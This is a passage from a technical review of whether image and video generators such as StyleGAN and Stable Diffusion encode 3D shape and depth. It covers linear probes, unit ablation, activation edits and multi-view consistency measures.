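| 0–7 | 43–506 | 0.99 | 0.016 | 0.75 |
| 0–4 | 123–506 | 1.04 | 0.019 | 0.74 |
| 0–2 | 251–506 | 0.67 | 0.028 | 0.76 |
| 3–6 | 59–187 | 1.21 | 0.017 | 0.73 |
| 6–11 | 7–59 | 0.84 | 0.033 | 0.69 |

The first three convolutions gave the best match in pose but a poor match in expression, as He and colleagues expected. However, convolutions 6 to 11 came second for pose, and the pictures show part of the reason. Because the edit had only small fields, it tore the face apart and forced the pieces to match the requested pose. He and colleagues note elsewhere that their landmark detector can find a face even in a badly damaged image, so a low pose error doesn't guarantee that the head has turned.

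This experiment shows where pose can be changed, because an edit that a network has learned to make can push a layer far from its usual behaviour. Alaluf and colleagues' resampling of ordinary codes shows instead where pose normally varies. Resampling is therefore the better guide to where a generator keeps pose, and the torn faces show how misleading learned edits can be.

In *Style-Aware Gloss Control for Generative Non-Photorealistic Rendering*, Jimenez-Navarro, Masia and Serrano (2026) knew exactly what varied in their training images. They made 10,080 pictures of painted objects by combining 20 shapes with four kinds of lighting, seven levels of gloss, six colours and three artistic styles, then trained a StyleGAN2 on the pictures without labels. Of the network's 16 layers, layers 0 to 5 held information about geometry and lighting, layer 6 gloss, layer 8 artistic style and layers 9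 to 15 colour. "Geometry" here means which of the 20 objects appears, so the study doesn't show that the early layers contain depth. Shape and lighting also share layers, so it would be hard to change one without the other by choosing layers alone.

### Early pose and later detail

These findings are compatible with the phase maps. The experiments with codes show which inputs change the pose, while the phase maps show what the layers pass along afterwards. Even if the first two codes fix the pose, later layers can contain coordinates that follow the face as it turns, because a change made early in the network is still present in every later feature map.

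Suppose the head from the earlier calculation has a mole on the tip of its nose. When the head turns 20 degrees, the nose tip moves from 0 to 1.03. The early layers could bend the coordinate pattern to match the new pose, so that the values that stand for "nose tip" now lie at 1.03. A later layer can then draw the mole wherever those values occur, without any information about pose or depth. The later layer's own code might make the mole darker, but the mole's position comes from the coordinate pattern.

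Only the bending of the pattern has to reflect the depth of the nose. The pattern in the later layers would look the same whether StyleGAN3 bends it by using a stored depth or by blending learned views. So we can't tell from detail following the surface in late layers whether the network represents the face's shape or a collection of views.

CoordGAN shows that a generator can have surface coordinates without any depth. Mu, De Mello and colleagues (2022), in *CoordGAN*, built the coordinates into the design. The generator starts from a flat square in which every point has two coordinates. A small network bends this square according to a structure code, and a separate code supplies colour and texture. Two pixels in different pictures correspond if they have the same coordinates in the original square. If $C^{1}$ and $C^{2}$ are the bent coordinate maps of two pictures, the partner of pixel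 $(i,j)$ is

$$T(i,j) = \arg\min_{p,q} \big\| C^{1}(i,j) - C^{2}(p,q) \big\|^2$$

To test the matches, Mu and colleagues used the coordinates to transfer labels for regions such as eyes, nose and mouth from one face picture to another. On one set of celebrity photographs, the transferred regions overlapped with the correct ones by 52.25% on average, compared with 48.50% when matching features from a StyleGAN2 encoder and 39.48% when matching features from an image-recognition network. The example pictures include successful transfers to faces in profile.

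CoordGAN's maps follow a face through a large turn, but each point has only two coordinates and no distance from the camera. Mu and colleagues say they have not explicitly modelled 3D structure, though they think one might be able to infer the viewpoint from the maps. They intend the bending to be smooth and to preserve the order of the coordinates, as when one stretches a rubber sheet. This makes some three-dimensional effects awkward, because such bending can squeeze the far ear into a thin strip but can't slide it behind the cheek.

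The full CoordGAN supplies its coordinate map to many layers. When Mu and colleagues supplied it only to the first layer, the overlap fell from 52.25% to 48.59%, and changing the texture code altered the person's identity much more. The coordinates then captured only coarse structure, such as the viewpoint of the face. In CoordGAN, then, input at the first layer is enough to set the viewpoint, but later layers also need the coordinates to put fine features in the right places. StyleGAN3's phase maps may carry similar coordinates through the network, so that later layers don't need them supplied again.

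### The missing depth probe

The most direct way to look for three-dimensional shape in StyleGAN3 would be to train a separate probe on each layer to predict depth or a mesh, but no published study appears to have done this. Zhu and colleagues did something similar for networks that recognise faces. Their probe reconstructs the original photograph from a layer's internal values, and it can use a flat description of the face, a three-dimensional one, or something in between. They found that the networks encode a face in two dimensions in the early layers and build a three-dimensional representation by the end. This doesn't show which layers of a generator would encode shape, because a generator produces a picture instead of taking one as input.

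*3D-GANTex* (2024) finds a StyleGAN3 code for a photograph and uses it to generate the face from several angles. A separate network, 3DDFA, then estimates the face's mesh from the generated pictures, without using StyleGAN3's activations directly. GAN2Shape also gets its shape from outside the generator.

The evidence for three-dimensional geometry in StyleGAN3's later layers is therefore the phase maps and the videos in which detail moves with the head. Both suggest that these layers encode position along the visible surface. A depth probe could test whether the layers that receive $w_1$ also encode the relief of the individual face, or only the angle at which it should appear.

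## Probing layer activations and intervening on them

Like the latent code, a layer's activations largely determine the finished image, so they must contain information about whatever it shows. In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) therefore ask how a layer encodes a tree rather than whether it does. A linear probe tests whether a linear function of the activations can recover the information, and an intervention tests whether later layers depend on the information in that form.

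### A linear probe for depth

Take one layer, and let $a(p)$ be the list of numbers that its feature maps contain at position $p$. A linear probe predicts the depth there as a weighted sum:

$$\hat d(p) = \beta \cdot a(p) + \beta_0$$

The weights $\beta$ are the same at every position and for every image. Training chooses them to minimise

$$\sum_{\text{images}} \sum_p \big(d(p) - \beta \cdot a(p) - \beta_0\big)^2 + \lambda \|\beta\|^2$$

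where $d(p)$ is the true depth, or more often the estimate of a separate depth network, and the last term discourages large weights. The network under study doesn't change. With 512 feature maps, the probe has only 513 adjustable numbers, so it can't do much computation of its own.

Researchers compare layers by training a separate probe on each and testing the probes on new images. In the 12-layer image classifier that Sanghavi studied, a linear probe's error was lowest at layer 8 and higher at the last layer. A small neural network with 257 times as many parameters did slightly worse at its own best layer, with an error of 0.92 metres against 0.88. Sanghavi concludes that the depth information is mainly linear, but the larger probe may have done worse because it had too few training images.

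Layers are harder to compare in a generator because their grids differ in size. StyleGAN2's first layer has a 4×4 grid, so a probe that works position by position can output only 16 depth values there, however much the layer encodes about the head. Letting the probe use the whole grid for every output pixel would give it 16 × 512 = 8,192 inputs per pixel, but the probe could then memorise the training faces much more easily.

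As with the latent offsets for bedrooms, a probe can score well just by assigning a depth to each kind of region. Suppose a layer has three feature maps that equal 1 on the tip of the nose, the cheeks and the ears respectively, and 0 elsewhere. On the example head from earlier, the nose is 3 units nearer the camera than the eyes, the cheeks are 2 units further away and the ears 7. A probe with weights of −3, 2 and 7 gets all of these depths right. For someone whose nose sticks out by only 2 units, it is wrong by 1, a tenth of the distance from nose to ear. The probe therefore produces a respectable depth map even though the layer encodes only where each part of the face is. Control tasks, which detect probes that memorise, would not reveal this problem.

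*Linear Semantics in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) reports that a linear transformation of a GAN's feature maps is enough to label the regions of the image it generates, with a segmentation network supplying the training labels. *Extracting Semantic Knowledge from GANs with Unsupervised Learning* (2022) describes a comparison with two more complex, non-linear extractors, in which linear classifiers again sufficed. A linear depth probe on a face GAN would therefore probably do fairly well through region labels alone. To be informative, it would have to beat a second probe given only those labels.

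### Switching units on and off

Bau and colleagues studied PGGAN generators trained on pictures of rooms and churches. They call each feature map a unit. To find out what a unit responds to, they enlarge its feature map to the size of the picture, mark the positions where its value exceeds a threshold, and compare this area $U$ with the area $S$ that a segmentation network labels as, say, "table":

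$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|U \cap S|}{|U \cup S|}$$

The score is 1 if the areas coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. One unit in a generator of dining rooms scored 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

In a living-room generator with 14 convolution layers, almost no units in the first layer matched an object, but many in layers 4 to 7 did. From layer 10 on, the units matched materials, edges and colours.

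A unit that lights up on trees needn't help to draw them. It might contribute to something that usually appears next to trees, or the later layers might ignore it. To find out, one has to change the unit and leave everything else alone. Bau and colleagues set a group of units to zero (ablation), or to a fixed high value (insertion), and let the remaining layers finish the picture. They define the average causal effect on an object as

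$$\delta = \mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{inserted}})] - \mathbb{E}[s(x_{\text{ablated}})]$$

where $s$ measures how much of the object the segmentation network finds in the picture $x$. An optimisation then searches for the small group of units with the largest effect.

Switching off 20 units removed most of the people, curtains or windows from generated conference rooms, depending on which 20. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared. Bau and colleagues suggest that the generator has learned no alternative to them, since chairs are nearly essential to a conference room. In another test, switching off 20 units that seemed to cause visual defects lowered the FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while switching off 20 random units left it almost unchanged at 43.17.

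The insertion experiments test geometry more directly. Bau and colleagues set the same 20 "door" units to the same values in different places. On a building, this produced a door whose size and orientation suited the wall, but it had no effect in the sky or on a tree. The inserted values contain no information about the wall, so the orientation must come from the rest of the network. The network could represent which way the wall faces, or it could have learned to associate slanted bricks with slanted doors.

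Depth is harder to test this way than the presence of a door. A door can be absent, and a segmentation network can count its pixels, but every face has depth, so setting a "depth unit" to zero has no obvious meaning. A correct change of depth may also be hard to see. If the camera is far away, moving a point along the line of sight leaves it at the same pixel, and only the shading around it changes. An experimenter who raises the depth and sees the nose move sideways may well be changing something other than depth.

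### Depth inside Stable Diffusion

The best-known attempt to both probe activations for depth and intervene on them used a diffusion model. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) probed the first version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained without depth data. The model is now old, so the exact scores are mainly of historical interest, but few later studies of generators have taken the argument as far.

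Stable Diffusion removes noise from a compressed version of the picture, here in 15 steps, and a separate autoencoder then converts the result into pixels. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures from varied prompts and discarded those that were corrupted, lacked depth (such as flat comic art) or were otherwise unsuitable. They used 246 of the remaining 617 to train the probes and the other 371 to test them. One network, MiDaS, supplied relative depth maps, and another, TRACER, separated the most prominent object from its background.

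They trained a separate linear probe for each step and each of the model's 16 self-attention layers, in which every position can draw on all the others. They scored the foreground predictions with the Dice coefficient (twice the area shared by the predicted and reference masks, divided by the sum of their areas) and the depth predictions with the root-mean-square error (RMSE), in relative units.

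| Where the probe gets its input | Step | Foreground (Dice, higher is better) | Depth (RMSE, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 5 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion | 15 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Autoencoder | 15 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Stable Diffusion with random weights, best result | 15 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The autoencoder is the more interesting baseline. By step 15 it receives a finished picture, which contains everything a depth-estimation network would need, yet a linear probe does poorly on it. Chen and colleagues have therefore found that Stable Diffusion puts clues to depth into a form that a weighted sum can use, not just that pictures contain such clues. The autoencoder is a weak baseline, though, because it learns only to compress.

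Depth appears in the early steps. The probe could outline the main object at the second step and the layout of a hotel room at the fifth, when the decoded picture still looked like noise to a person. MiDaS, applied to the half-finished pictures, failed until step 11. The layout evidently forms before the details. It is harder to say whether that layout includes distances or only the positions of the bed and walls, because the region-label problem applies here as well. Chen and colleagues think it unlikely that their foreground probe recognised particular kinds of object, since the pictures included people, vehicles, furniture and animals. That argument is reasonable for the foreground but weaker for depth, because a rule such as "floor near, sky far" works in many pictures.

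### Moving the foreground

A linear probe also provides a recipe for an edit. The smallest change to the activations at one position that raises the predicted depth by $\delta$ is

$$a' = a + \delta\, \frac{\beta}{\|\beta\|^2}$$

since $\beta \cdot a'$ is then exactly $\beta \cdot a + \delta$. Chen and colleagues approached the same goal by gradient descent. They specified the map they wanted the probe to output, adjusted the activations until it did, and let the model carry on from there. The prompt and the starting noise stayed the same.

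For the foreground, the researchers took the mask of each main object and shifted it by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, in pictures 512 pixels wide. They made five shifts for each of the 371 test pictures and edited the layers in the second half of the network during the first five steps. In the new pictures, the main object had a median Dice overlap of 0.69 with the requested position. The original pictures scored 0.46, because a large object overlaps with its own shifted mask. Editing later steps didn't move the object, which is consistent with the layout being settled early.

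They did the same with depth maps, shifting each one and editing all the self-attention layers during the first three steps. The median error between the shifted depth map and the new picture's depth map was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the unedited picture.

So changing these activations does affect the later computation, and in the intended direction. But shifting a depth map sideways mostly means moving the same objects to a different place, which a model could do just as well if it encoded only a flat layout with each object in its region. The measurement has the same weakness because it relies on MiDaS, which also supplied the probe's labels.

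In another experiment, Chen and colleagues changed depth itself. They copied an object's depth values to another part of the depth map, then made the copy more and more distant. A second object appeared in the picture and receded, sometimes becoming blurred. This is closer to the evidence one would want, but it consists of a few handmade examples. They also shrank the distant copy in the requested map to respect perspective, which partly explains why the object in the picture became smaller.

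Chen and colleagues found that depth was generally encoded more weakly in Stable Diffusion's convolution layers than in its self-attention layers. They reason that depth requires information from the whole picture, which a small convolution can't reach on a fine grid. StyleGAN's synthesis network has no self-attention, but each of its layers receives the code $w$, which describes the whole face, so the weakness may not carry over.

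### Near or far, and the same from the other side

Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, replaced depth maps with yes-or-no questions about two regions of a real photograph. Is region A further away than region B? Do they lie on the same plane? Is B the shadow of A? For each region, they average a layer's features to get $v_A$ and $v_B$, and a linear classifier answers from the difference $v_A - v_B$. For depth, this amounts to comparing two linear readings, $\beta \cdot v_A$ and $\beta \cdot v_B$. (For symmetrical questions, such as whether the regions share a plane, they use the absolute difference.)

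The researchers chose the layer and noise level using one set of photographs and measured the result on another, which keeps a lucky choice of layer from inflating the score. In Stable Diffusion, the second of the four levels that build the picture back up from the coarsest grid worked best for all seven properties. The best amount of noise varied by property, from very little for material to considerably more for planes.

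The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a true pair above a false one, so random guessing scores 50%. Stable Diffusion scored 99.6% for depth, 96.3% for shared planes and 95.4% for shadows. It scored lower on perpendicular planes (86.0%), on whether two visible pieces belong to one partly hidden object (84.8%) and on material (83.6%). The recognition network DINOv2 was about as good overall.

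The depth score is high partly because the question is easy. Zhan and colleagues used only pairs of regions in which one was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, also scored 99.2%. When El Banani and colleagues tested full depth maps, a smaller version of CLIP gave blurry, inaccurate ones that seemed to capture little more than that floors are close to the camera. A network could therefore score almost perfectly on which region is further away while encoding very little about shape.

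El Banani and colleagues also tested whether models that capture depth in a single view are consistent across views. Scores on the single-view tasks were strongly correlated across models (above 0.82), but the correlations for matching points across views were much lower. Matching got worse at large changes of viewpoint, especially for Stable Diffusion, which went from among the best models to among the worst. It made systematic mistakes with chairs, matching a leg to the leg on the same side of the picture even when the chair had turned around.

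One would expect this from a network that combines part labels with positions in the image. El Banani and colleagues call such features "view-consistent, not 3D consistent", and suggest that the models may have learned a series of linked views. Even an accurate depth probe on a face generator would not rule out that possibility.

### Flat, low-relief and full 3D forms

The graphics probe of Zhu and colleagues converts what a network has encoded about a photograph of a face into a depth map, albedo, lighting and a viewing direction, then renders these to reproduce the photograph. If a flat depth map is enough to reproduce the photograph, the probe does not have to produce one with relief.

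Zhu and colleagues attached probes to layers 3, 5 and 11 of a 12-layer network, using celebrity photographs and pictures rendered from scans of 41 heads at 13 angles. At layer 3 the depth maps were flat. At layer 5 the surface normals varied but the depth hardly did, as in a low-relief sculpture that looks right only from the front. At layer 11 the face had its full depth. The probes' viewing direction was always straight on to the depth map in the lower layers, but at layer 11 it turned to match the head. They see Marr's three stages of vision in these results.

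Two design features weaken the conclusion. The network learned through the probes by reproducing the photographs, so training pushed it to supply whatever the renderer needed, unlike an ordinary face-recognition network examined after training. The lower probes also each covered only part of the picture, a quarter of its width at layer 3 and half at layer 5. A small patch of cheek looks much the same whether it is flat or curved, so part of the progression may come from the size of the patch.

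Even a clear result from a recognition network would not transfer directly to StyleGAN, which turns a code into pixels and need not reverse the steps of recognition. A generator creates the picture, so it never has to recover depth that the picture leaves uncertain. A simple reversal would put 3D shape in the early layers and flat patterns in the late ones. GAN Dissection loosely fits that order, with objects in the middle layers and edges near the end, and so does StyleGAN, which sets the pose early. However, StyleGAN3's phase maps suggest that position along the surface persists into late layers.

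### Video generators and viewing direction

Recent probes predict more than a single depth map. *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?* (December 2025) takes four frames of a video and trains a probe to output the depth of each frame, the movement of the camera, and the position of every visible point in one shared coordinate system. The point positions are the most demanding output, because they have to be consistent across all four frames. The probe is a four-layer transformer, which is far more capable than a weighted sum. To show how much the probe could do by itself, the researchers also trained it on features from DINOv2, which processes each frame separately, and from Fast3R, which learned from 3D data.

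| Network | What it learned from | Point error, objects | Depth error, objects | Point error, scenes | Depth error, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Single images | 0.559 | 0.209 | 2.814 | 0.534 |
| V-JEPA (not a generator) | Video | 0.439 | 0.214 | 1.576 | 0.613 |
| CogVideoX | Video | 0.485 | 0.231 | 1.748 | 0.608 |
| WAN2.1-14B | Video | 0.284 | 0.151 | 1.051 | 0.323 |
| Fast3R | 3D data | 0.262 | 0.145 | 1.379 | 0.514 |

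The best video generator, WAN2.1-14B, came close to Fast3R on objects and beat it on scenes, which came from a collection Fast3R had not trained on. DINOv2 had slightly lower depth errors than V-JEPA and CogVideoX, but the highest point errors on both objects and scenes. Ranking these three networks by depth error alone would therefore give the wrong order for how well they encode a shared 3D structure.

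Larger models didn't reliably have lower error. The error fell by 23% from the small to the large version of WAN but rose by 2% between the same sizes of CogVideoX. In every generator tested, middle layers with a little noise in the input worked best, much as Zhan and colleagues had found for images. The researchers suggest that late layers specialise in producing the colours of each frame.

These probes use real videos, and none of the experiments changes an activation. Ding (November 2026) used both probes and interventions on still images, mainly rendered scenes of two spheres. Besides decoding the viewing direction $\alpha$ from the activations, Ding went the other way and predicted the activations from $\alpha$:

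$$\tilde h(\alpha) \approx W \begin{pmatrix} \cos\alpha \\ \sin\alpha \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\tilde h$ is the difference between the two spheres' features, minus its average along the camera's path. The matrix $W$ has two columns and is the same for all scenes, so the activations have to trace a circle or ellipse in one shared plane. This is a stricter test than decoding, which could succeed even if the activations were arranged differently in every scene.

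In the image generator PixArt-α, the plane accounted for less than half of the variation in new scenes up to block 5, and 71% at block 6. It accounted for 5% with a single sphere's features, so the direction lies in the relation between the two spheres. Across the eight models, the share ranged from 41% to 87%, and the models with the highest shares weren't the ones whose direction was easiest to decode. With scanned household objects, no model had a plane shared across pairs, but each pair had its own.

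Ding's interventions include the control that the earlier ones lacked. Erasing the plane raised the error at the next block to 37 degrees. Erasing six other directions that together held at least as much variation raised it to only 9, even though this disturbed the model's output almost four times as much. The effect therefore depends on which directions one erases, not just on how much variation they hold. By the last block, however, the error from erasing the plane had fallen to 13 degrees. The later blocks evidently recovered most of the viewing direction from other parts of the picture.

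This also helps to explain why Ding could not turn the view by editing the plane, while Chen and colleagues could move objects. Ding changed the activations only where the spheres were, and the floor, shadows and background still showed the old viewpoint. Chen and colleagues edited the whole grid. When Ding used optimisation to find the edit instead, the spheres received 42% of the adjustment although they made up 5% of the picture. The rest was spread too thinly to change the perspective.

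In *GAE*, Lu, Yin and colleagues (2026) intervened on a larger scale by changing the code that a video generator produces. This code is usually a compressed representation of how each frame looks. They replaced it with one built from the features of a network that reconstructs 3D scenes, and kept the generator's design and training procedure the same. On one collection of house tours, the error in the camera's path fell by about half. A code can evidently contain enough information to draw good frames and still leave the generator to infer much of the geometry. Because the study compared newly trained models, it doesn't show which activations an existing model uses.

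### Which of these tests GANs have had

| Test | On GANs | On other networks |
|---|---|---|
| Matching single units to objects, then switching them on and off | Yes, for rooms and churches | – |
| Linear probe for regions of the picture | Yes | Yes, for foreground in Stable Diffusion |
| Non-linear depth prediction from a generator's features | Yes, in StyleGAN2 | Yes |
| Linear depth probe, layer by layer | No published study found | Yes, in Stable Diffusion and an image classifier |
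| Editing activations through a depth probe and measuring the new picture | No published study found | Yes, in Stable Diffusion |
| Probing viewing direction at unfamiliar camera positions | No published study found | Yes, in eight image models |

The non-linear depth prediction comes from *HandsOff* (2022), a method for producing labelled training data. It trains ten small neural networks on a StyleGAN2's features and combines their outputs, which include region masks, landmarks and depth. Faces are one of its four subjects, but the face labels came from a collection of region masks, so the depth maps are presumably of another subject. *HandsOff* doesn't compare layers or test whether StyleGAN2 itself uses the depth information.

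Zhan and colleagues probed VQGAN's transformer, which learned to predict the patches and did not train against a discriminator, so their VQGAN result is not another exception. The transformer had the lowest scores of the five networks they tested, including 91.8% for depth.

StyleGAN would in some ways be an easier subject than Stable Diffusion because it makes a face in one pass, with no later steps that could undo an edit. Bhattad and colleagues' latent offsets suggest that depth is easy to extract from StyleGAN2's layers. The geometry of a face also allows precise predictions. A researcher might find a direction in some layer's activations that seems to encode the length of the nose, and use it to lengthen a nose from 3 units to 4. The tip should then move across the picture from 1.03 to 1.37 units if the head is turned by 20 degrees, but only the shading should change if the head faces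 the camera. A direction that just slides the nose across the picture would move the tip in both cases.

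## Whether a generated face stays the same object when it turns

A nose that is 3 units long when the head faces forward should still be 3 units long after the head turns. StyleGAN can change the nose's length between angles and still make a convincing picture at each one, because the discriminator evaluates each picture separately. Consistency across views is therefore a stricter test than a plausible depth map for one view, because the same shape has to fit every picture.

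In the simplest case, where the camera is far away and each point keeps its height, exposing an error takes at least three pictures, because any two pictures a known angle apart fit some depth for every point. Suppose the nose tip of the example head is at 0 from the front, at 1.03 after a turn of 20 degrees, and at 1.60 after 40 degrees. The frontal and 20-degree pictures fit a nose 3 units long, but the frontal and 40-degree pictures fit one of 2.5 units, so no rigid head could produce all three.

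A generator can pass this test by blending flat views, so passing doesn't prove that it stores a shape. Failing is more informative, because a generator that rendered one rigid head from each angle would always pass.

### What the measures can miss

The most common measure for faces relies on ArcFace, the face-recognition network that Haas and colleagues used to keep edited faces recognisable. ArcFace converts a picture into a list of numbers $f$, and two pictures of the same person should give lists that point in similar directions. The identity distance is the angle between them:

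$$\theta = \arccos\frac{f_1 \cdot f_2}{\|f_1\|\,\|f_2\|}$$

Some papers report the cosine instead, where 1 is a perfect match. *FaceLit* (2023), for example, renders each face from two random viewpoints and averages the cosine.

A recognition network responds to features that distinguish people, so it may not respond to a nose that shrinks by half a unit, and it can respond to changes that don't affect identity. *VoLux-GAN* (2022) describes a generator with a 3D volume, yet the generator's similarity scores fell from between 0.77 and 0.80 at the two viewpoints next to the reference view to about 0.60 at the two outer ones.

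Reprojection error tests geometry more directly. It uses the depth map of one view to calculate where each pixel should appear in another view, then compares the colours there. It doesn't need a true second view, which doesn't exist for an invented person. *Pippo* (2025) adopts it partly because comparing generated views with a true view unfairly penalises plausible alternatives.

Comparing colours can mislead, though, because a misplaced pixel on a smooth cheek has almost the right colour, while a highlight that slides correctly across the skin counts as an error. *WBench* (2026) therefore reports separate scores for how far matched points land from their predicted positions, which is sensitive to distorted structure, and for differences in colour, which are sensitive to flickering texture.

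The calculation also requires depth and camera positions, which StyleGAN doesn't supply. *MEt3R* (Asim, Wewer and colleagues, 2025) estimates both views' geometry with DUSt3R, a network that predicts a 3D point for every pixel in a pair of pictures. It uses these points to project image features from one view into the other, and the error is 1 minus the average cosine similarity of the features. Comparing features instead of colours makes the score less sensitive to lighting. Real videos score slightly above zero because DUSt3R and the features are imperfect.

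Asim and colleagues found that an older measure, TSED, can give good scores to visibly inconsistent pictures. TSED checks whether enough matched points obey epipolar geometry, which requires a point in one picture to lie on a particular line in the other. For a sideways turn seen from far away, those lines are horizontal, so a nose of any length would pass. Their own measure, MEt3R, also compares only two pictures at a time. DUSt3R could fit a nose of 3 units to one pair and 2.5 to the next, and both pairs would score well.

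A third approach is to reconstruct depth separately from two viewpoints and check whether the surfaces coincide. *StyleSDF* (Or-El, Luo and colleagues, 2021) did this for 1,000 faces, each seen from the front and from one side. It placed both depth maps in the same coordinates and took the median distance from each point to the nearest point of the other map. The median keeps hidden areas and backgrounds from dominating the score, but a nose covers much less than half of a face, so its length could differ between the views without affecting the score. Several papers also report a "depth error" that doesn't compare views. In *BallGAN* (2023), it is the difference between the generator's depth map and another network's estimate for the frontal view.

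### A mesh steadier than its generator

Pan and colleagues used identity distance to compare several ways of turning faces. For each method, they sampled 100 faces and made 20 pictures of each as it turned from −20 to 20 degrees of yaw. They measured the yaw with Unsup3d's viewpoint network, then computed the ArcFace angle between the frontal picture and the others.

| Method | Average identity drift | Largest identity drift |
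|---|---|---|
| HoloGAN | 47.38° | 69.24° |
| SeFa | 41.79° | 60.73° |
| GANSpace | 41.17° | 58.93° |
| StyleGAN2, guided by the recovered shape | 39.85° | 57.21° |
| Renderings of the recovered mesh | 28.93° | 43.02° |

(Each figure is an average over the 100 faces. HoloGAN is an early 3D-aware generator.)

Guiding StyleGAN2 with the shape that GAN2Shape recovers reduced the drift by only 1.3 degrees compared with GANSpace. Rendering that shape directly reduced it by another 11 degrees, so the shape drifts less than the generator it was recovered from. One explanation is that the head's shape varies slightly across StyleGAN2's images of a person, and fitting a single surface to all of them averages out the variation.

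But the mesh also has only one albedo image, so its eyebrows, wrinkles and hairline are the same in every picture, whereas StyleGAN2 generates them again each time. This alone might explain the lower drift, even if the recovered shape were poor. A flat card with a portrait printed on it becomes only 6% narrower when it turns by 20 degrees, and ArcFace would probably still recognise the person. One could test this by rendering the same albedo on a flat card and on the starting ellipsoid. If they also drifted by about 29 degrees, the mesh's advantage would come from its texture. Pan and colleagues don't report this control.

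The measure is rough, since even the mesh scored almost 29 degrees, although a rigid head with fixed colours remains the same person by construction. Some of that comes from ArcFace's sensitivity to pose, and some probably comes from flaws in the renderings. StyleGAN2's 40 degrees therefore overstate how much the person changes. Real people photographed at the same angles would provide a better baseline than zero.

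*3D GAN Inversion for Controllable Portrait Image Animation* (2022) found a similar gap after changing the pose of edited faces. Across six comparisons, the cosine similarity was between 0.64 and 0.69 for an ordinary GAN and between 0.79 and 0.80 for a 3D-aware one. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because a 3D-aware generator reuses its colours as well as its shape.

*3DFaceShop* (2022) tested whether fine detail stays consistent by following fixed lines of pixels through the teeth and hair as the camera moved smoothly. The texture was inconsistent in DiscoFaceGAN and GAN-Control, two generators that let users set the head pose, so a generator can produce the requested pose and still change details such as the teeth.

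### Shadows and vanishing points

A single picture can also be geometrically inconsistent. Ceiling, floor and window edges that are parallel in a room must all point towards one vanishing point in the picture, and shadows from the sun must all match one position of the sun. Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, tested whether generated pictures obey these rules of projective geometry, the mathematics of how a 3D scene maps onto a flat image.

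Researchers tested four open image generators (Stable Diffusion XL, Kandinsky-v3, DeepFloyd IF and PixArt-α) and two commercial ones, DALL-E 3 and Adobe Firefly. None of these is a GAN, and the pictures showed rooms and streets rather than portraits, so the results are only indirect evidence about StyleGAN.

The researchers first trained an ordinary classifier to distinguish real from generated pictures by their pixels. They kept the pictures on which it was unsure or wrong, to remove those with obvious flaws in colour or texture. They then trained three classifiers that never receive the pixels:

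- One receives the outlines of objects and their shadows.
- One receives the straight lines in the picture.
- One receives a perspective field, an estimate at each pixel of which way is up and how far the line of sight tilts from the horizon.

All three classifiers trained on Kandinsky's pictures. Their AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.97 across the tests. AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random generated picture as more likely to be generated than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5. On the pictures where the pixel classifier did no better than guessing, the line classifier scored 0.82 for rooms and the perspective classifier scored 0.84 for streets.

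Sarkar and colleagues conclude that generators can't reliably reproduce the geometry of real images, but the scores show only that the geometry differs. A generator that showed every room straight on would produce unusual lines without any mistakes in perspective. Even simple statistics, such as the number and average length of the lines, gave AUCs between 0.58 and 0.75 on the full test set.

The classifiers also transferred poorly to DeepFloyd's pictures. After training on those pictures, they could detect them but did worse on pictures from the other generators. Classifiers that had learned the rules of perspective should transfer better, so these probably relied partly on patterns specific to one generator.

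Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) offer a further reason for caution in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*. They gave four recent image generators the same prompts and estimated a depth map for each picture. A classifier using only the depth maps identified the generator 87.72% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The generators differed in their typical range of depth and apparent focal length, among other things, though these differences are not necessarily errors.

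The best evidence in Sarkar and colleagues' study that generated images contain real errors comes from individual examples. Heat maps of what influenced the classifiers highlight cars on one street whose shadows fall in different directions, and window bars that don't match the perspective of the room. Anyone can check these errors, but the researchers describe some other highlighted areas as plausible but hard to confirm. The examples also don't show how often such errors occur.

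No published study appears to have repeated the test on the image generators of 2025 and 2026. *ControlVP* (2025) still describes inconsistent vanishing points as a prominent problem, especially for buildings, and offers a way to correct them.

### Newer tests on video

Recent work has mostly moved to video, where the camera can move around a scene and show it from many angles. Fan and Favaro (2026), in *GeoT2V-Bench*, tested whether a generated clip is consistent with a single static 3D scene. They generated 3,840 clips using 12 configurations of video generators with public weights, from prompts such as a slow orbit around a statue.

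For each clip they estimate the camera's path, then fit a 3D scene that may deform over time. Next they freeze the scene at its median shape and render it along the same path. If $F$ is the movement of the pixels in the clip and $\hat F$ the movement in the rendering, the score for a pair of frames is

$$1 - \frac{\|F - \hat F\|}{\|F\|}$$

A score of 1 means the frozen scene moves exactly as the clip does, and 0 means the mismatch is as large as the movement. Among clips with enough camera movement to test, the median score ranged from −1.00 for MAGI-1 to 0.21 for the two best configurations.

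MAGI-1 also ranked first on appearance alone, with the lowest error when Fan and Favaro compared single frames with the rendering. But 45% of its clips didn't have enough usable movement to test. A scene that hardly moves is easy to keep the same, a problem that also affects the identity scores in W+. Fan and Favaro caution that estimating the camera or fitting the scene can fail too, so a low score isn't entirely due to the generator.

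Additional training can reduce geometric inconsistency. *VideoGPA* (2026) trained the video generator Wan2.2 to favour geometrically consistent clips. On still scenes with a moving camera, the generator's epipolar error fell from 0.594 to 0.499. This complicates Sarkar and colleagues' suggestion that accurate geometry requires a new kind of generator and not just more data, although most of the error remained.

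### Building in a volume and a camera

3D-aware generators go further and make the shape explicit. HoloGAN (2019) keeps a coarse 3D grid of features, rotates it to the requested angle and flattens it into a 2D feature map, which ordinary convolutions turn into an image. The user controls the rotation directly, but Or-El and colleagues note that HoloGAN doesn't produce a surface one could inspect.

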